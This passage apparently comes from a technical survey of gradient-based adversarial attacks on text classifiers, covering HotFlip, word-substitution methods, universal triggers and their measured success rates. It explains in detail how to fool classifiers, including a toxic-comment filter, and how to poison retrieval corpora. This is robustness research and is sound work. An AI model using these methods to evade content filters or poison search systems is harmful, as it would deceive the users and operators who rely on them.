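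(T + 1)^W − 1

where the −1 removes the unaltered text. A ten-word sentence with three substitutes per word has 1,048,575 variants. A 71-word review with 15 substitutes per word has about 3 × 10⁸⁵. A perturbation budget reduces the number, but not by enough. Changing exactly one word of that review gives only 1,065 variants, which a computer can check quickly, while changing up to five gives about ten trillion.

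A cleverer search is not guaranteed to avoid this. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) defined the attacker's task as changing at most m words, each to a substitute from a fixed list, to maximise the classifier's score for a chosen wrong class. They proved that this task is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the length of the text. Their proof shows that the subset sum problem, finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, can be reduced to the attacker's task.

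For example, a hypothetical classifier adds up a number for each substitution and assigns the wrong class only if the total is exactly 18. If the available substitutions are worth 4, 7, 9 and 14, the attack succeeds only by combining 4 and 14. Testing the substitutions one at a time would not reveal this pair, because none of them changes the label alone.

The theorem applies when the classifier can be almost any function and the attacker wants the best combination. Lei and colleagues showed that the task stays hard for some convex classifiers, but this does not make it hard for every trained network. Real classifiers rarely behave like the one above. An attacker can also stop at the first combination that changes the label, which may be much easier to find than the best one.

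The task becomes easy if the attacker trusts the first-order estimate. The estimated effect of several substitutions is the sum of their separate estimated effects, so the attacker can pick the best substitute for each word and then make the m changes with the largest estimates. One gradient is enough to score all 1,065 substitutions in the example review. Lei and colleagues object that the estimate is accurate only near the original word's embedding, and a synonym's embedding may be far away.

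Another way to make the task manageable is to add substitutions greedily, taking the best available one each time. If no substitution helps more after other changes than it did before them, a property called submodularity, the resulting score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified text networks have this property. The first is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of consecutive words. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that the final weights are not negative and that every substitute considered increases the output of the filters. The second is a recurrent network, which reads words in order, with a memory of a single number and further restrictions on its weights and activation function. Most text classifiers in use do not meet these conditions, so the 63% guarantee does not cover them,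 but it suggests why greedy search might do well.

### Where to edit and what to put there

Attackers can use the length of the gradient at a word's embedding to help decide where to edit, since it measures how sensitive the loss is to changes at that position. The gradient's direction helps them choose what to put there, because it shows which changes raise the loss.

A sensitive position may have no useful substitute. Suppose that in "a good film" the gradient at "film" is (0, 3), which is longer than the gradient at "good". If the only substitute for "film" is "movie", and its embedding differs from that of "film" by (0.2, 0), the estimated effect of the change is zero. Replacing "good" with "decent" is the better edit. Most early attacks still chose the position and the replacement separately. *TextGrad* (2022), a gradient attack, optimises both together.

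### Choosing a replacement by direction

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the direction of the gradient to choose words. Their target was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, trained on a little over 2,000 film reviews with a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers. They noted that, unlike in vision, the set of legitimate embeddings is finite, and handled this as follows:

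1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Compute the derivative of the current class's score with respect to each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. These derivatives are part of the model's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.
3. Find the dictionary word whose difference from the current word best matches, sign by sign, the direction that lowers the score.
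4. Make the replacement, and repeat with another word until the label changes.

The attack changed the classifier's label for every training review, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. Step 1 does not specify how to choose the word to replace, so the gradient determines only its replacement.

In the three-word example, this rule selects "decent", because its difference from "good" matches both signs, while the difference between "awful" and "good" matches only one. The rule uses signs as FGSM does, but in FGSM a limit on how much each pixel can change justifies them. Replacing a word changes all 128 numbers at once by amounts the attacker cannot adjust, so there is no reason to count a tiny derivative as much as a large one.

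Papernot and colleagues measured the 100% error rate on the LSTM's training reviews and did not report a success rate on unseen ones. The model had largely memorised the training reviews, since it classified all of them correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews. The attack could also replace a word with any other in the dictionary, and one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" in place of "I". The researchers left grammar and meaning to future work.

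Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, kept closer to the image attacks. They altered the embeddings first and then replaced each altered embedding with the nearest word. They computed the alterations with FGM, a version of the fast gradient method, and DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly estimates the shortest way to the decision boundary. As the three-word example shows, the steps must be large enough that the nearest word is no longer the original, and the replacement is only near the point the attack computed.

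They tested it on IMDB film reviews and on two-class and five-class sets of Reuters news articles. Their main finding was that the altered texts differed from the originals by only a few words, and that in many cases changing one word was enough to change the label. They also measured text quality by Word Mover's Distance, which adds up how far the embedded words of one text must move to become those of the other. Two days after posting the paper, they temporarily withdrew it because it "lacks some crucial details", so these results are weak evidence. Liang and colleagues later commented that the method avoids gibberish words but depends heavily on the size and quality of the embedding space, and that many of the published examples read unnaturally.

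### Finding the words that matter

Liang and colleagues used the size of the gradient and had people do most of the writing. Their main target was a character-level convolutional network that sorts descriptions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into 14 classes such as "Company", "Building" and "Film". They also attacked a word-level convolutional network trained on film reviews, product reviews and a set of opinions.

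For each training text, they computed the gradient with respect to every character and marked the 50 characters with the largest derivatives. A word with at least three marked characters counted as "hot", and adjacent hot words formed a hot phrase. The most frequent hot phrases of a class were candidates for insertion, such as "historic", "church" and "located" for the class "Building". To decide where to edit the text under attack, they used the same calculation to find the phrases that supported its current label.

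Liang and colleagues inserted, altered or deleted text. Inserting "historic" into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the label from "Company" (99.7% confidence) to "Building" (88.6%). Misspelling "film" as "flim" changed the label of a film's description from "Film" to "Company". The misspelling came from a collection of common typing errors, and they used the derivatives only to confirm that it moved the input in the desired direction. Deleting "British" from a description of a television series lowered the confidence in "Film" from 95.5% to 60.5%, which was not enough to change the label.

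When inserting a single phrase wasn't enough, they added a sentence that contained several such phrases and stated a true or invented fact. In one example, they added to a description of an aircraft that the plane had appeared in an American romantic film, and the classifier then labelled the aircraft as a film. This meets the definition of an adversarial example because a reader still knows that the text describes an aircraft, but the added sentence is false.

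Liang and colleagues made 26 such examples by hand from the DBpedia test set, with an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals each. The classifier assigned all 26 to the intended class, but this is not an attack success rate, because people worked on each text for about 15 minutes until it succeeded. In a separate test, 23 students classified altered texts with 94.8% accuracy and original ones with 94.2%, so the edits had not hidden the subject from readers.

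The gradient helped only modestly here, because blanking out words one at a time and measuring how the classifier's confidence changed identified about 80% of the same class phrases without access to the parameters.

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the editing. Their classifier was a convolutional network whose input was the number of times each word occurred in a text. They estimated every word's importance from one gradient, rather than deleting each word in turn to see how far the probability of the current class fell. They then worked through the words, starting with the most important.

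The program worked through the words one at a time until the label changed. It deleted important adverbs. For other words, it listed candidates from three sources: synonyms, typing errors that are themselves valid words (such as "god" for "good") and keywords from the film's genre. It then used the gradient to rank these candidates and replaced the word with the best one. If the word was an adjective and the best candidate was an adverb, it instead put the adverb in front of the adjective. The gradient therefore influenced both which words were changed and how, but the program could only use candidates from the lists.

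| Data and candidate list | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Texts whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, with genre keywords | 74.53% | 32.55% | 90.64% |
| IMDB reviews, without genre keywords | 74.53% | 57.31% | 42.76% |
| Twitter, author's gender | 63.43% | 50.10% | 58.53% |

The accuracy figures understate the attack's success. The program tried to flip whatever label the classifier had given, so when it succeeded on a review that was already misclassified, the new label was correct. Since there are only two classes, the last two columns together imply attack success rates of about 89% on IMDB with genre keywords and 40% without them.

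Much of the gain from genre keywords may come from changing the review's meaning. These words indicate one sentiment within a genre and the opposite sentiment across all films, as "hilarious" might count against a horror film. Samanta and Mehta chose them to pull the text towards the other class. They measured similarity with a software package, which gave averages of 0.92 with the keywords and 0.97 without them, but they did not ask readers to judge the reviews. Even a typing error can change the meaning, as when "a real winner" became "a real whiner" in one of their examples.

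They also tried to automate Liang and colleagues' approach for comparison, and changed the labels of only 0.64% of the IMDB reviews. They acknowledged that their version might not be exact, because Liang and colleagues had not described their rules clearly. If their version was roughly faithful, the 26 successes were mostly due to the people who wrote the insertions.

The length of the gradient seems to be a fairly dependable guide to which words to replace. Lei and colleagues later found that an attack that chose words this way and then tested substitutes on the model itself succeeded much more often than one that also used the gradient to choose the substitutes.

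### Altered embeddings without any text

Someone who wants to train a classifier, not to deceive one, can avoid the return to words altogether. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, altered the embeddings during training and fed them straight into the rest of the network. If s is the list of all the embeddings in a text and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the alteration is

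r = ε · g / ‖g‖

This is the fast gradient step for a budget on Euclidean length, so the words to which the loss is most sensitive move furthest.

With a fixed ε, the network could make the alteration negligible by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training text. They found that ε = 5 worked well on IMDB. An average review there has 239 words, each with 256 coordinates, so its embeddings together form a vector of length roughly 250, and the alteration is about 2% of that length.

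An attacker who can only submit text cannot change the embeddings directly. Miyato and colleagues pointed out that the altered embedding does not correspond to any word and that an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They therefore presented the method as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. A variant that needs no labels cut the IMDB error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

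Such alterations can sometimes be turned back into text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes a related training method whose alterations are easier to match to real words. The paper builds an adversarial example by finding the most altered word and replacing it with the word that best matches the alteration. In one review, changing "this" to "that" switched the classifier's label from negative to positive. The paper reports that the alterations from Miyato and colleagues' methods hardly ever produced such effective texts.

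## HotFlip and the search for the best character swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) starts from the edits that produce valid text and uses the gradient only to estimate how much each one would raise the loss. An attacker who rounds an altered embedding to the nearest word instead computes an ideal point first, then has to accept whatever word lies near it. Daniel Lowd, one of the paper's coauthors, had tested good-word attacks on spam filters with Meek in 2005. *HotFlip*'s main target was a classifier that reads characters, which keeps the list of candidates short because an alphabet has dozens of entries, compared with thousands in a vocabulary.

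### Scoring a swap

A character model represents each position in a text by a one-hot vector over the alphabet. Swapping character a for character b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, turns the 1 at a into a 0 and the 0 at b into a 1. The change is therefore a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the input gradient leaves only two entries:

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

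Here x is the one-hot vector at that position, the letter in brackets indexes one of its entries, and J is the loss on the correct class. The best swap has the largest difference across all positions and characters.

Take the text "ab" and an alphabet of a, b and c. Suppose the gradient is (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) at position 1 and (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) at position 2. Four swaps are possible:

| Swap | New text | Estimated change in loss |
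|---|---|---|
| Position 1, a to b | bb | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Position 1, a to c | cb | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| Position 2, b to a | aa | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Position 2, b to c | ac | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

Changing the second character to a wins with 0.6. Changing the first to c should make the classifier more confident in the correct class.

Subtracting the current character's entry doesn't change the ranking within one position, because every candidate there has the same amount subtracted, but it can change the ranking across positions. If the entry for b at position 2 were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the entry for a at that position would still be the largest in the gradient, but the estimated gain from swapping a in would be only 0.1. The attacker should then change the first character to b.

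The loss has a derivative even for a character that isn't in the text, because the model multiplies the one-hot vector by its table of embeddings, and raising any entry slightly above 0 would change the result. By the chain rule, the derivative for b is the dot product of b's embedding and the gradient at the embedding layer. In the earlier example with the gradient (−2, 1), the derivatives are −1 for "good", 0.6 for "decent" and 4.5 for "awful", so the differences from "good" are 1.6 and 5.5, as before.

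HotFlip's estimate is therefore no more accurate than one computed from embeddings. But every candidate it compares is a text the attacker could submit, and a single comparison determines both where to edit and what to put there. HotFlip also avoids the ties that make a sign step ineffective on one-hot vectors, because its estimate keeps the size of each derivative.

HotFlip increases J, the loss on the correct class, so it moves the text away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, nevertheless list it among targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to use a different loss. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, minimised the loss on the word they wanted the system to produce. After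 they changed the German "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", the system produced "psychopath" instead of "therapist".

### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of swaps. The model stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with blanks. With five slots, "cat" is c, a, t, blank, blank. Inserting h after the c gives c, h, a, t, blank, so the second slot changes from a to h, the third from t to a, and the fourth from blank to t. HotFlip adds the estimates for these three swaps to get the estimate for the insertion. Deleting the a instead gives c, t and three blanks, which takes two swaps. The swaps don't affect the next word because it has its own slots.

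The estimate for an edit made of several swaps is the sum of the estimates for each swap, so an edit could score highly just because it is long. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each estimate by the length of its change vector. Every swap adds one −1 and one +1 to that vector, so the vector for N swaps has a Euclidean length of √(2N). For example, a single swap with an estimate of 0.6 scores 0.6/√2 = 0.42, which is higher than the 0.9/√6 = 0.37 for an insertion that takes three swaps and has an estimate of 0.9.

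This makes an insertion near the start of a long word score lower than one near its end, even if the raw estimates are equal and a reader would see one typing error either way. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Ebrahimi and colleagues tried dividing by this length and by the sum of the absolute entries in their translation work, and reported that neither had much impact.

The chain has a weakness that rescaling can't fix. A convolutional model detects short runs of letters and tends to respond the same way wherever they appear in a word. Moving "at" one position to the right should therefore change the model's output little, but the estimate adds a term for every letter that moved, as if the attacker had replaced each one independently.

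### Searching for several edits

One swap is often not enough, so a greedy attacker applies the best edit, computes a new gradient on the altered text, and repeats. HotFlip's stronger version uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step instead of only one, then extends each by one edit.

The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of the estimates along its path. For three edits c₁, c₂ and c₃,

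score = estimate of c₁ on x₀ + estimate of c₂ on x₁ + estimate of c₃ on x₂

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first edit and x₂ is the text after the first two.

In the "ab" example with a budget of two edits, a greedy search moves to "aa", which scores 0.6. Suppose the best edit from there adds 0.1, for a total of 0.7. A beam search of width 2 also keeps "bb", which scored 0.3. If changing its second b to c adds 0.8, the beam search finds "bc" with a total of 1.1. The greedy search cannot reach "bc" because it has one edit left and would need to change both characters of "aa".

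Each estimate comes from the gradient of the text at that step, so it takes earlier edits into account. But the sum still includes the errors in earlier estimates. If the true loss of "aa" rose by only 0.2, the path's score still includes the estimated 0.6, even though the model has to compute the true loss of "aa" before it can compute the next gradient. In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues corrected this by ranking each path by its true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit, and found that this worked better than summing estimates.

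How much a wider beam helps depends on the text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip against a toxic-comment classifier they had trained on Wikipedia discussions. They allowed only swaps and counted how many it took to stop the classifier labelling a toxic comment as toxic. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, so they also gave averages without these comments. The last column shows the time per attack, relative to a beam of width 1.

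| Search | Swaps, all comments | Swaps, without repeated profanities | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 (greedy) | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| Width 3, testing candidates on the model | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

For most comments, greedy search was almost as good as a beam of 10. Nearly all of the benefit of beam search came from comments with repeated profanities, where the averages imply roughly 79 swaps for greedy search and 18 for a beam of 5. This is probably because disguising one insult has little effect while others remain, so the estimate for the next single edit poorly predicts the combined effect of several edits. A beam of 5 took only 16% longer than greedy search overall because it needed fewer steps.

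### What the gradient saves

For a text of L characters and an alphabet of size |V|, one forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of all L × |V| swaps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that each swap would otherwise need its own forward pass.

With 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 edits, the two searches compare as follows:

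- with gradients: about 10 × 20 = 200 forward passes and as many backward passes
- without gradients: about 10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2.8 million forward passes

Testing every swap takes 14,000 times as many forward passes as using the gradient. This ratio is the number of characters times the size of the alphabet, so the saving grows with both. The gradient also requires a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass and reduces the advantage to a factor of roughly 4,700. The attacker must also sort through 14,000 estimates for each text in the beam, and insertions and deletions take longer to score than single swaps because each is a chain of swaps.

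An attacker can also combine the two methods by using the gradient to pick 100 candidate swaps for each text in the beam and then testing those on the model. This would take about 20,000 more forward passes, less than 1% of the computation needed to test every swap, and would avoid some of the errors in the gradient's estimates.

### Where the estimate fails

A character swap can't be broken into smaller steps, so the gradient predicts its effect less reliably than it would for a small change. PGD can recompute the gradient after each small step, but HotFlip can only do so after a whole swap.

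In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates on a German test set. They applied the swap with the highest estimate in every word, then compared the estimated rise in loss for each sentence with the true rise. The estimates varied less than the true rises, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. They concluded that the estimate was good enough for ranking edits.

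This is only indirect support. Both figures are totals over the words in a sentence, so both tend to be larger for longer sentences, which would produce some correlation even if the individual estimates were poor. The test also included only swaps that the gradient ranked first, so it could not show whether any lower-ranked swaps were better.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of word swaps with their ranking by actual effect. Most of the effective swaps were near the top of the gradient's ranking, though not always first. The gradient is therefore better for making a shortlist than for choosing a single swap. This is expected if the estimates are noisy, because a swap can rank first either because it is very effective or because its effect is overestimated. An overestimated swap is more likely to rank first when there are more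 candidates, so the problem should be worse for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens than for an alphabet of 70 characters.

Testing a shortlist on the model helped with both character and token swaps. In Gil and colleagues' character experiment, it lowered the average number of swaps from 4.5 to 3.2, even with a narrower beam. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the effect for tokens on the language model GPT-2. Their attack chose up to 30% of the positions at random and used the gradient only to select replacements. The model's average loss in predicting the next token was 3.92 on the original texts. It rose to 8.91 when the attack used only the gradient's top-ranked replacement at each position, little more than the roughly 8.5 from random replacements, and to 11.65 when the attack tested the top 100. The first few extra candidates helped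 most, raising the loss by 0.22 each between one and five candidates, compared with only 0.01 each between 50 and 100.

*GlitchMiner* (2024) instead limits its search to a small region of tokens, because a first-order estimate is most accurate close to its starting point. This improves the estimates and reduces the number of tests needed on the model, but it excludes distant tokens, which may include the most damaging ones.

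Researchers still use HotFlip's estimate, usually to shortlist replacements that they then test exactly. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) studies an attack on search systems that compare the embeddings of queries and passages. The attacker creates a passage to rank highly for many queries. At each step, the attack picks one token of the passage at random, takes the 100 replacements with the highest estimates, and computes the exact effect of each. Producing a 50-token passage took about four hours on one graphics processor, mostly because the attack computed gradients separately for each pair of query and passage. Averaging the query embeddings beforehand cut this to 15 minutes.

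*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* criticises this attack for choosing positions at random, because the search can return to a position where it has just failed to find an improvement and repeat the same tests. The paper proposes ranking candidates from all positions together, as HotFlip originally did.

The effect of an edit can also depend on the other edits. A second misspelling may add nothing if the model already fails to recognise the word, and computing a new gradient after each edit accounts for this. Some edits work only in combination, and beam search can find such a combination only if it happens to keep the first edit, which looks unpromising on its own.

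These errors make the search use extra edits or miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget. They do not produce false successes, because the attacker runs the classifier on the final text to check whether the label has changed. HotFlip's success rates are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable a classifier is at a given budget.

### Character attacks on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of 120,000 training and 7,600 test texts. These short news texts are divided equally among four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). Their classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM, in which convolutional filters six characters wide build an embedding for each word from its letters, and a two-layer LSTM then processes these embeddings in order. The classifier misclassified 8.27% of unaltered test texts and outperformed an earlier network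 that had achieved the best results on some benchmarks.

The attacker could swap, insert or delete up to 10% of a text's characters, using beam search with a width of 10. Every edited word had to be absent from the vocabulary. This rule prevented changes such as "mood" to "food", which a reader would take as a different word rather than a misspelling. Crowd workers classified the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals.

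Ebrahimi and colleagues ran this attack on a tenth of the test set, varying how confident the classifier had to be in its wrong answer for an attack to count as a success. Beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the classifier had to give the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and random character edits did much worse. At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. In a separate test on the full test set, with swaps only and no confidence requirement, the success rate was 98.16%.

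The two examples in *HotFlip* each change only one character. The classifier moved a text about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, from World to Science/Technology with 95% confidence when "mood" became "mooP". It moved a text about the British politician Gordon Brown from World to Business with 94% confidence when "opposition" became "oBposition". Judging by the 4.18% average, most texts needed more than one edit. The Soweto text was also easy to flip, because the classifier had given the correct class a probability of only 57%.

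About 80% of the edits the attack chose were swaps. It chose deletions twice as often as insertions, so roughly 13% were deletions and 7% were insertions. Dividing by √(2N) may have contributed to this, because it lowers the scores of insertions and deletions that need a long chain of swaps, and inserting a character takes one more swap than deleting one at the same place. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models by making one edit to every word, swaps damaged translations from French and Czech the most, but insertions did more damage to translations from German. The preference for swaps on AG News may therefore not hold for other models and languages.

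### Word swaps

HotFlip works on word-level classifiers with the same mathematics, because words can also be represented as one-hot vectors. But a replaced word is much more likely than a misspelled one to change what a reader understands.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a word swap only under these conditions:

- The cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings is above 0.8. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
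- Both words are the same part of speech.
- The original word is not a stop word, such as "the" or "of", since replacing one often makes the sentence ungrammatical.
- The new word is not another form of the old one.

In the three-word example, "good" has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "decent" and −0.51 with "awful". The similarity condition therefore excludes "awful", even though its estimate is more than three times that of "decent". Real embeddings do not always separate opposites so clearly, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences.

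The target was a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the attack produced 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps each, or 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly.

In one of the 41 examples, a review calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive, although a reader would still take the praise for the title as part of the complaint. The classifier apparently gave the positive word too much weight and the rest of the sentence too little. The conditions also allow some bad swaps. Replacing "exudes" with "infuses" satisfies all of them, but the actor in that review then "infuses none of the charm", which isn't idiomatic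 English.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the yield was too small for large-scale experiments. The 2% is very weak evidence about whether word-level models are robust, because it depends at least as much on how many substitutes pass the conditions as on how the classifier reacts to them. Without such conditions, Papernot and colleagues' attack had changed the label of every training review. The 2% also cannot be compared directly with the success rate of over 90% on AG News, because the task was different and the attacker could change a tenth of the characters.

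### Why character models are more brittle

Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the difference to how each kind of model finds the embedding of a word. A word-level model looks it up in a table and gives all misspellings, which are not in the table, the same "unknown word" embedding. A character-level model computes the embedding from the letters, so it can embed any string. Its embedding space is therefore more densely filled, and they argued that a small edit is more likely to move a word close to a different word.

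To illustrate this, they took words that HotFlip had altered and listed the vocabulary words whose embeddings were closest to each result:

| Original | Altered | Nearest words in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
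| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The model's embedding of "llps" is closer to "lips" than to "Alps", so a text about mountains loses a word that may have helped to identify its subject. In most of these cases the embeddings follow spelling more than meaning, except for "actr", which stays close to words on the same subject. These examples illustrate the account but don't test it, because Ebrahimi and colleagues only listed altered words whose original was no longer among the five nearest neighbours. They did not report how often this happens, or whether word-level models fare better under the same attack.

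Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) made that comparison on SST in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. Their attacker could transpose two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key, but could not edit stop words, words shorter than four letters, or the first or last letter of any word. For a single edit, they tried the allowed edits on the model until one changed the label, so the results don't depend on the quality of a gradient estimate. For two edits, they kept the most damaging single edit and tried every allowed edit to the remaining words. Three of the four classifiers were recurrent networks that differed in their input, and the fourth was BERT, a larger pretrained model that reads pieces of words.

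| Input | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Pieces of words (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

After one edit, the word model lost 26% of its correct answers, the character model 54% and BERT 49%. These results support the claim that character models are more brittle than word models, and extend it to models that read pieces of words, such as BERT. Word models are also vulnerable, because turning an informative word into an unknown one can change the predicted label.

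Pruthi and colleagues explained the gap by the number of options the attacker has. Almost every misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word model the same input, so trying more of them rarely helps the attacker. A character model receives a new input each time, and any of these might cause an error. If so, adding a letter should do much more damage than transposing two, because it can produce many more strings, but only to models that receive those strings as different inputs. The results fit this prediction. With one edit, the character model's accuracy was 53.6% under transpositions and 33.8% under added letters, a difference of almost 20 points, compared with about 4 points for the word model.

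The two explanations are compatible. The number of distinct inputs determines how many attempts the attacker gets, and the crowded embedding space could explain why so many of them succeed. Results for the model that read both words and characters suggest that the number of distinct inputs is not enough by itself to make a model vulnerable. That model also receives a different input for each misspelling, but it lost only 30% of its correct answers after one edit, close to the figure for the word model.

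## Gradient attacks on transformer classifiers

BERT is a transformer, a network that represents each token by repeatedly combining it with information from the other tokens in the text. In most transformers, the tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and BERT's has about 30,000 entries. A common word is usually a single token, while the tokeniser splits a rare or misspelt word into several. Because such a model reads tokens rather than characters, HotFlip can still estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, but not of swapping a character.

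### Why a character swap loses its gradient

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give the example of "boston", which the tokeniser keeps whole, and "bosfon", which it splits into "bo", "sf" and "on". In a character model, this one-letter edit changes a single one-hot vector, but in a transformer it replaces one token with three and shifts every later token by two positions. The transformer has no one-hot vector over the alphabet, so the loss has no derivative with respect to the "t" or the "f". The tokeniser matches strings against a list, and back-propagation cannot pass through that matching.

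An attacker can still try misspellings one at a time, as Pruthi and colleagues did with BERT. To use the gradient, the attacker has to work with tokens. As with HotFlip's word swaps, the chain rule gives e_b · g as the derivative for token b, where e_b is the token's embedding and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. HotFlip's difference between two derivatives then becomes

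estimated change in loss from replacing a with b = (e_b − e_a) · g

A transformer also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, but this vector is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels out.

The embedding form is more convenient for large vocabularies. In BERT-base, g has 768 numbers, while a one-hot vector has about 30,000. Ranking the whole vocabulary at one position takes about 23 million multiplications, compared with roughly 85 million per token for a forward pass.

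### One phrase for many texts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this estimate to search for a short phrase that causes errors when added to almost any text. They called such a phrase a universal trigger. For a trigger t, a set of texts x and the label ỹ that the attacker wants, the task is to

minimise over t the average of loss(ỹ, f(t; x))

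where f(t; x) is the model's output for the text with the trigger in front. The loss is now measured against the wrong label, so the attacker wants the token with the most negative estimate.

The estimate is a dot product with the gradient, so averaging the gradients first gives the same result as averaging the estimates. The attacker therefore needs only one dot product per candidate token, however many texts are in the batch. In this invented example, the embeddings of tokens P and Q differ from that of the current trigger token by (1, 0) and (0, 1):

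| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the trigger position | (−3, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−0.33, −1) |
| Estimate for P | −3 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Estimate for Q | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An attacker who cares only about the first review should choose P. For a universal trigger, Q is better because it helps a little on every review.

Wallace and colleagues started from a trigger such as "the the the" and updated it over successive batches. At each position, they shortlisted the tokens with the best estimated loss, for example the top 20, and then measured each one's actual loss on the batch. This worked much better than accepting the top-ranked token untested. Keeping several partial triggers in a beam search hardly helped against classifiers. They also tried moving each embedding a small step and rounding to the nearest token, but this took longer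 to converge.

"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" tested a recurrent sentiment classifier trained on SST film reviews. The search for trigger words excluded sentiment words so that it could not return words like "amazing". Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. None of the classifiers in these experiments was a transformer, but the search needs only token embeddings and a gradient, which transformers also have.

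The most extreme results came from natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. A reader might take "nobody" as denying the sentence, which would make the new label defensible. The new label is harder to defend when the added word is "championship", which lowered accuracy to 0.83%.

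These words can be found without a gradient. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in the training data by how strongly each was associated with the label "contradiction", and "nobody" came first. They then used other top-ranked words as triggers. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut a model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first. An attacker who counted words in the training data could have done almost as well as one with the model's parameters, because the gradient attack mainly exploited a flaw in the dataset.

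Triggers were much less effective on contradictory pairs, where average accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. A fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap in every pair.

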